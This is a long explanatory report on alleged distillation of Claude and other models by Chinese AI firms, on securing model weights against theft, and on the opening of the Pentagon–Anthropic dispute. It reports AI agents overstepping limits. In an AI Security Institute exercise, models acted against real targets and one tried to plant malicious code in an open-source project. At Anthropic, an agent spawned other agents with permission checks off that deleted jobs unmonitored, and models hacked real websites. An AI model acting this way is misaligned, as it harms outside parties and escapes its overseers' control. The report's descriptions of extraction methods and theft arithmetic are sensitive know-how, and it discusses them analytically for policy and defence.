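A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. The answer to a hard mathematical problem may be a single number, from which the student model can learn little about how to solve the next problem, but the trace can give it thousands of intermediate steps to imitate. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the copied data would be very hard to train on without these traces. Lambert also suspects that Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

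Copiers look for ways around such restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them. The written reasoning may differ from the hidden trace, but it can still teach a student model to solve problems in steps. In October, Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI protected reasoning traces.

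Records of agents at work are valuable for a similar reason. A record of a programming task might contain the instructions, each command the agent ran, the error messages and the corrections. The internet has plenty of finished programs but far fewer complete records of how someone wrote and fixed them. In February, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, which made it an unusually useful teacher model. He expected that advantage to shrink within months.

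A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would provide the scores needed for reinforcement learning. The student can then learn from its own answers instead of only imitating Claude's.

A student model does not get the teacher's weights, architecture or original training data. Someone who stole Claude's weights would have Claude itself, whereas a distiller has a different model that resembles Claude mainly on the kinds of task the distiller asked about. The student can also pick up superficial habits. Some Chinese models tend to introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to their training on Claude's text.

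Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, since some safeguards are separate filters that training on a model's answers does not copy, and developers who want useful answers have little reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic did not publish safety tests of the models it said had benefited from distillation.

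### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a prompt and Claude's answer.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another.

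| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought | Some of Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers acceptable to Chinese censors | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and records that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
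| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use | Technical records, and timing that matched its product plans |

Individual prompts could look innocent. A typical one asked for a data analyst's insights, supported by complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is weaker evidence, because ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models.

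Anthropic could observe the accounts and prompts directly, and companies that had seen the same activity on their own systems confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to each company. It also could not see what happened to the answers afterwards, so it inferred that they were used in training from the kind and quantity of prompts and, for MiniMax, from the model the company released afterwards.

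OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies including DeepSeek used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and collect answers systematically.

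In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign. It told two senators that the operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. If the accusation is correct, publicly naming three other companies in February did not deter these operators.

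### The September advisory

The US government was making the same accusation by then. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable then asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

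On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the most detailed official account, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the companies gained access through cloud providers, resellers that hide users' identities, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers.

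Three agencies that can compare information from several developers are better placed than Anthropic to spot a campaign that targets them all. But they did not publish the evidence for each entry in their long lists of copied models, and some entries are hard to accept as written. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but DeepSeek could not have copied either American model by mid-2025.

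They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have affected K3. The Moonshot list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers is very different from evading a ban on access to Claude. These problems are a reason to be careful with the details, but they do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made independently.

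The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. Government awareness alone would not make the copying economic espionage either, because that crime depends on whom the taker meant or knew the theft would benefit.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

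In a fuller reply, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique used around the world, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not address the alleged false accounts. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives some support to the claim about American companies. It reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it.

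### How much of the rivals' ability came from copying?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which suggest how much the companies wanted the answers but don't measure how much the answers helped. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data. The Chinese companies could do this, but their American accusers don't have the data or the models.

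The amount of text collected gives a rough idea of how much it could improve a model. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens in the stage of training that relies most on such examples, and Lambert thought ten times as much would have been reasonable. By that standard, the two companies had collected enough to improve their models considerably. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, although DeepSeek may have had others that Anthropic did not detect.

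Copied answers are most useful after a model has learned general language from a very large amount of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning follows, often on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the results.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that copying gives a model a useful start but that most of the large gains come from reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are a poor substitute. The developer must also build its own varied tasks and reliable checks on the results. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. It learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour.

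More data from a stronger teacher does not always help. Lambert reports that some answers unexpectedly make the student worse, and that the best teacher is often not the strongest model available. A student can also outperform its teacher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

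Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' answers, and Lambert builds open models, so both have reasons to oppose restrictions, while Anthropic has commercial reasons to want them. The technical argument is still a strong reason to doubt the agencies' "critical core" claim. If copying were the main source of ability, Chinese companies would need much less reinforcement learning than they appear to use.

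But a good start can matter a lot when models become outdated within months. Lambert acknowledges that a company lacking examples of agents at work can gain quickly by copying them. Copying probably saved Moonshot and MiniMax time and money, especially on coding agents, but the public evidence does not support a more exact estimate. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data.

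### What 16 million answers would cost

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens and the buyer paid $25 per million tokens, the 32 billion tokens would have cost $800,000. At Lambert's higher estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the cost would be $4 million to $10 million at the same price. The real bill may have been lower, since the agencies say that companies saved money by sharing subscriptions.

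DeepSeek said training V3 cost $5.6 million, a figure that became famous because American developers were spending far more. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly extracted.

The $800,000 and the $5.6 million measure different things. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of any data. The $800,000 would buy examples but none of the computing needed to train on them, and three companies would have split the cost. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost only $7,500.

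The answers may have been worth much more than that small sum. To produce them itself, a company might have to train a model as good as Claude or pay specialists to write out solutions. Beren says that companies supplying such expert work earn billions of dollars, and that distilling from a model is much cheaper and gives similar quality. A developer's saving is the difference between what it would have spent without the copied answers and what it spent with them, which is not measured by either the $800,000 or the $5.6 million.

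### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

American developers have a straightforward complaint under contract law, since their terms forbid customers to use answers to build competing models and the accounts were allegedly fraudulent. Winning is harder, because the developer would have to prove who was behind the accounts and how much it had lost, and the party that accepted the terms may have been a reseller. The developer would then have to collect the money from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

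Copyright law could even weaken a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, which collected public posts from its site. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and the judge held that it could not use its terms of service to create a private copyright system. An AI developer that tries to control how others use its models' answers may face the same objection, although its case would be stronger if the copier used false identities to gain access.

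The developer is also unlikely to own a copyright in the answers. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, and developers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist in the output. Copyright does not protect an ability, such as correcting code, even if a competitor imitates it closely.

Trade secret law is more promising for developers, but also less certain. An answer that a developer sells to any customer is hardly secret, and the law allows people to study a product they have bought. The developer could reply that it hides the reasoning behind its answers, and that lying about who you are to get access is misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper means.

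It could also cite *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a dispute over life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote on Compulife's website, but a competitor had used software to collect millions. In 2020 an appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could be misappropriation even if each quote was public. A court might view collecting millions of Claude's answers the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from an existing database that the competitor was in effect rebuilding, while a model writes a new answer to each prompt.

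This uncertainty also affects what the government can do. It sanctioned Ding's company under a law that covers significant theft of trade secrets, so to use the same law against MiniMax or Alibaba, it would have to treat distillation as such theft. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

### Making copying harder

Developers look for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce. The agencies advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions whose use is far out of proportion to their price. Anthropic has built software to detect coordinated accounts and attempts to extract its models' reasoning. It has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers most often exploited the programmes for these groups.

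Each developer sees only its own part of a campaign spread across several models. A proxy network might send some prompts to Claude and others to GPT and Gemini, so its use of each could look modest. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and the agencies want such sharing across the whole industry. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare signs of the same network, each can close accounts it might otherwise have missed. Because they compete, it makes sense for them to share evidence about suspicious accounts without exchanging customers' conversations or discussing prices.

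The agencies' most troubling recommendation is that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This could spoil the copied data without alerting the copier. But The Next Web notes that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If that customer were relying on the model to write medical software, the harm could be serious. Refusing service or asking for proof of identity would at least give the customer a chance to object.

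Some copying does not require an account, because the copier can buy conversations from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) identifies this route as particularly elusive. A developer can block a suspicious customer but has little control over a legitimate customer who sells old chats.

The surest defence would be for developers to offer their best models only inside their own products, where they can control more of what users see. Lambert doubts that any leading company will do this for long, because other businesses pay to build on its models. Hiding more of a model's reasoning costs less, but makes its answers harder for honest users to check.

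### Sanctions and their side effects

Members of Congress have proposed bills against unauthorised distillation, and the government has threatened sanctions. Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" in *The Distillation Panic*, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026). He thinks it confuses a standard training method with abuses such as using false identities and trying to trick a model into revealing its reasoning. He fears the confusion will lead to rules that hurt American companies building on Chinese models. A law aimed at fraudulent access would avoid much of this problem because it would leave distillation itself legal.

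In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the U.S. government's plan would frighten Chinese developers. They already cannot buy Claude openly, so another ban on access would change little. Financial sanctions could make them lose investors and customers abroad, but would hurt a global company such as Alibaba more than a start-up that sells mostly in China. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation to justify suppressing Chinese companies.

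Lambert thinks limiting chips is far more effective than policing how people use models' answers, because getting forbidden access to a model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, and that people who credit Chinese progress to ingenuity alone wrongly conclude that export controls have failed.

### Who copied first?

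American developers trained their models on other people's books, articles and code, often without asking or paying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics find it strange that the company now objects when others train on its models' text, and one reader of Interconnects remarked that Anthropic at least gets paid when someone distils Claude.

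Beren makes a milder version of the complaint. In his view, American companies distil from human experts, whom they pay to write out their reasoning, while Chinese companies distil from American models and from each other. The experts agree to this, whereas Anthropic did not agree to have its models distilled. A distiller may also use the answers to compete directly with the company that supplied them, though many writers and programmers now make the same complaint about AI.

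Anthropic's past conduct makes it harder to argue that learning from someone else's work without permission is always theft, though it does not entitle a competitor to open thousands of false accounts. In the authors' case, the judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not build a permanent library of pirated copies. The same distinction would suit distillation, allowing a company to learn from answers it obtained honestly but not from those it got by deception.

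Developers' terms are stricter than that, and they apply to Americans too. Lambert recalls that academics and builders of open models in the United States worried for years about breaking these terms, although he knows of no action against the smaller ones. Sequoia Capital, which invests in technology companies, points out that an American developer may lawfully learn from an open Chinese model but not from GPT or Claude, even if the Chinese model learned from them first. OpenAI and Anthropic could sell licences for distillation, but that would help their competitors catch up.

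## Guarding model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Someone who stole Claude's weights would have the model itself, not just the imitation that distillation produces. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI protects its weights well enough to stop skilled government hackers. Anthropic had admitted much the same about its own security in August.

### What a thief would gain

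RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A thief with enough chips could run the model without the developer's filters and logs, and could train it further to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic could not shut off a stolen copy of Claude the way it can close the account of a customer who misuses the model.

The weights would also make distillation easier, since the thief could see every next-token probability without opening any false accounts.

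A model that makes scientific discoveries is an even more attractive target. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Someone who stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat the discovery, even if the company had guarded the result well.

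Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. One theft would therefore rarely save a Chinese developer more than a year. But a thief who kept access to Anthropic's systems could also take each new model.

### Thirty-eight methods of attack

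RAND's 2024 report sorts 38 methods of attack into nine categories. In one category, the attacker runs unauthorised code on the developer's machines. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* gives the examples of exploiting a flaw that already has a fix and exploiting a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Other attackers log in with stolen passwords, break the access controls, or bypass them by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as those on the specialised software that trains and runs models.

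The remaining four categories depend less on ordinary hacking. An attacker might tap a cable or pick up signals that equipment gives off, enter a building, compromise a supplier, or recruit an employee.

A developer is exposed if it leaves any one of these nine categories unblocked. Even so, RAND considers weights easier to protect than training methods, because a company can know where every copy of its weights is, while knowledge of the methods is spread among many people and documents.

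### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. It also suggests measures for each level, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes these benchmarks as preliminary. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report. A company could adopt every measure listed for SL3 and still fall short of that level if a criminal gang could get in.

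SL1 should stop amateurs. It requires basic precautions such as prompt software updates, strong passwords and some limits on who can open which files.

A system at SL2 should stop a competent professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on an attack, or who tries many companies and steals from the easiest target. RAND's measures for SL2 are mostly good industry practice. The developer keeps weights on its servers and off employees' laptops, requires a second proof of identity at login, and pays specialists to look for weaknesses.

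SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Researchers use software that lets them query a model or run experiments on it but not copy the weights. The developer also has to run a programme to detect disloyal employees and have outside experts attack its systems as a determined thief would.

SL4 is meant to defend against a routine operation by a state's intelligence service with about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. The developer has to isolate the machines that hold weights from the internet, strictly limit what can leave them, and check the hardware and software it buys for tampering. It also has to protect the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer protects them.

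SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. RAND's proposals include completely isolated networks for research, physical limits on how fast data can leave a building, and new hardware that holds the weights and releases only answers. In 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years of research and help from national security agencies.

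### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

The Financial Times cited two people familiar with security assessments of both companies as saying that each was at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3." She called this well below what a company would need against a state such as China.

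Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not verify the report, and that neither company immediately answered its questions. The exact rating is uncertain because an outside assessor can miss weaknesses as well as defences that the company keeps secret.

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is different from RAND's similarly named SL3, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the standard should protect weights from most attackers outside government, including criminals and corporate spies. It excluded state attackers using new kinds of attack and "sophisticated insiders".

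Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as any insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. This can include ordinary engineers whose jobs give them that access, as well as trained spies. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against.

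RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic doesn't claim to stop every attacker that SL3 covers. This gap supports the Financial Times' account without relying on its unnamed sources.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, left the same attackers out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them, and that it was investing heavily to change this. A cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights but blacked out caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide its weaknesses from attackers, but readers cannot tell how serious those weaknesses are.

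OpenAI has published less about which attackers it can stop. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it described a research network that allows outgoing connections only to approved destinations, and said that sensitive access can require approval from more than one person. Both measures are sensible, but OpenAI did not claim they would stop an attack by a state.

### Why a fixed defence gets weaker

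Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more targets. It also expects attackers to have more reason to steal the weights as identity checks and defences against distillation make Claude harder to exploit through ordinary access.

AI also helps attackers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, after removing normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets outside the exercise, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project behind a genuine bug fix, though it initially picked the wrong project. RAND's security levels assume that a criminal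 gang can afford only a certain amount of skilled work. If agents do that work cheaply, a defence that would have stopped the gang in 2024 may no longer stop it.

AI agents inside the company can create risks similar to those from insiders. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would probably have prevented it. No one stole anything, but an agent with that much freedom could be useful to a thief who took control of it.

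### How long would a theft take?

Among the controls that Anthropic listed in February was a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The limit works because weights are so large. The time needed to move them is:

Days = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / bytes the thief can send per day

A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill a file of 4 terabytes, or 4,000 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could move that file in about 53 minutes. If the developer lets only 50 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the model, a thief would need at least 80 days.

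Customers' answers use some of that allowance. At roughly four bytes per token, a company that sends out a trillion tokens a day sends 4 terabytes of text, the size of the whole model. A single limit for the company would have to be too high to give much protection. But if the company divides its service among 100 separate groups of machines, each group sends only 40 gigabytes of answers a day. If each group is limited to 50 gigabytes a day, a thief in one group can take 10 gigabytes a day and needs 400 days to copy the model. Taking more would delay customers' answers, which somebody should notice.

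Compression would shorten these times, so the developer needs a generous margin.

The limit is only useful if the developer discovers the theft before it is finished. xAI noticed Li's alleged copying after 17 days. In that time, a thief sending 10 gigabytes a day would have about 4% of the file, too little for a working model. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's uploads, which would be long enough to send the whole file at that rate.

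A daily limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The developer also sometimes has to move a whole model quickly, for example to a new data centre. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and blocks their storage in unapproved places. These controls matter most on routes where a daily limit would obstruct the developer's own transfers.

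### Protecting weights inside the chip

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and an attacker who controls that computer may be able to read them.

Confidential computing is designed to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The developer's key server releases the key to the weights only after verifying that the processor is genuine and running approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Nvidia has offered this feature on its data-centre chips since the H100. It is especially useful to developers that rent computers from a cloud company, because they no longer have to trust the company's staff with the weights.

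The protection depends on the processor's keys staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to a server to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. It could also undermine the proof that Nvidia's protection relies on. Guards and locked server rooms are therefore still necessary. The hardware that RAND proposed for SL5 would go further, because it would hold the weights permanently and have no command for exporting them.

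### The record of thefts and leaks

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads with backing from about 30 governments, identified no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. By early December 2026, there was still no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's guarded weights.

The known leaks of weights came from people who had permission to use them. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

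The New York Times reported in 2024 that in early 2023 a hacker had read messages in an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models and keeps their weights.

In March 2026, Anthropic exposed draft documents warning of "unprecedented" cyber risks from its Mythos model, which early customers were already testing (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*). The source code of Claude Code also leaked that year. Neither leak contained any model weights.

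In April a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. It ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take weights or customer data.

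The unauthorised use in that incident ended when Anthropic disabled the key. If the contractors had copied the weights, disabling the key quickly would not have stopped them from using the model.

No theft of either company's model weights is publicly known. This is encouraging, but it does not show that none has happened. A state could have stolen weights quietly, since the developer would still have its own copy and the thief would have every reason to keep the theft secret. A developer that discovered a theft might also choose not to announce it.

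### Promises, legal duties and who checks

Anthropic's main commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. Anthropic can therefore change them, as it did when it stopped covering theft by insiders with access to systems that process weights. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

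Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, as it did for the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

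The requirement for "adequate" security is vague, so the EU has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Signatories must decide which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders. The suggested measures include encrypting stored weights and limiting who can access them. A signatory that discovers a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, should send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download.

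California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. But they must report a theft of weights under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, so they would not have to report a theft by a spy who used the model only for research.

Independent checks are still limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report about models acting against their developers' wishes, but this was not an audit of weight security. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had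 not, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A company cannot rely fully on its own monitoring. thezvi notes that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an Anthropic evaluation, and that they hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The failure shows that a company can wrongly believe a system is isolated, although no stored weights were involved in this case.

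### Why security slows research

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that, according to Rosen, the companies would need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Each of these measures would interfere with how AI researchers work. They constantly download open-source software, and on an isolated network someone has to inspect each new package before they can use it. They also rely on AI agents that search the web. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to look at its weights directly, so strict limits on access could slow safety research too.

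Anthropic's models for American government agencies give some idea of the delay isolation causes. They run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. In February 2026 the most capable of them was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while ordinary customers already had Claude Opus 4.6. Isolation may not explain the whole gap, since the government models also get extra training for government work. Running a model on an isolated network is also much easier than training one there.

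Anthropic has accepted a larger delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

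### Compulsory standards and state help

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do far more about security and "should frankly be required to". A company that pauses alone gives its competitors six weeks to gain on it, whereas a rule that binds all of them lets each keep its position. A theft would also harm people who had no say in how much the company spent on security.

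A badly written rule could waste much of that money. Anthropic dropped the fixed lists of controls in its earlier policies because it found them "overly rigid", and a legal list would be harder to update. Companies might also pass inspections while remaining vulnerable to theft. RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, which avoids part of this problem if skilled testers try to break in and report whether they succeeded. The testers could give the details to a regulator and publish only the result, so that the public would know more than it does now and attackers would not learn how to break in.

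A rule would also have to specify which models deserve such expensive protection. Guarding a model like a state secret makes little sense if anyone can download one that is just as good. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* makes this complaint about Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, arguing that the open model GLM 5.3 is equally capable. The EU code's exemption is a reasonable answer because it concentrates the burden on the newest models, where even a few months' lead could matter if AI is speeding up AI research.

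SL3 looks like a fair legal minimum for those models. Its measures are demanding, but companies can already adopt them, and a company that says its models could help people make weapons has a weak case for leaving them open to its own staff. Requiring SL5 immediately would amount to a ban, since in RAND's view no company could reach it without years of further research.

Developers would need the government's help to reach the higher security levels. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A company can't prepare for a method of attack that only the intelligence agencies know about, and a private firm can't reasonably be expected to match a foreign state's $1 billion operation alone. But officials who test a developer's defences would learn where its weights are and who can reach them, which is a risk because the developer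 may later be in a dispute with the same government.

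## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which was running Claude on its own systems and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to allow two uses, the government threatened to force it to allow them, then excluded the company from defence work and told every federal agency to stop using its products. By the end of September, two courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had acted legally.

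### The contract and the two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the court ruling *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

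Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

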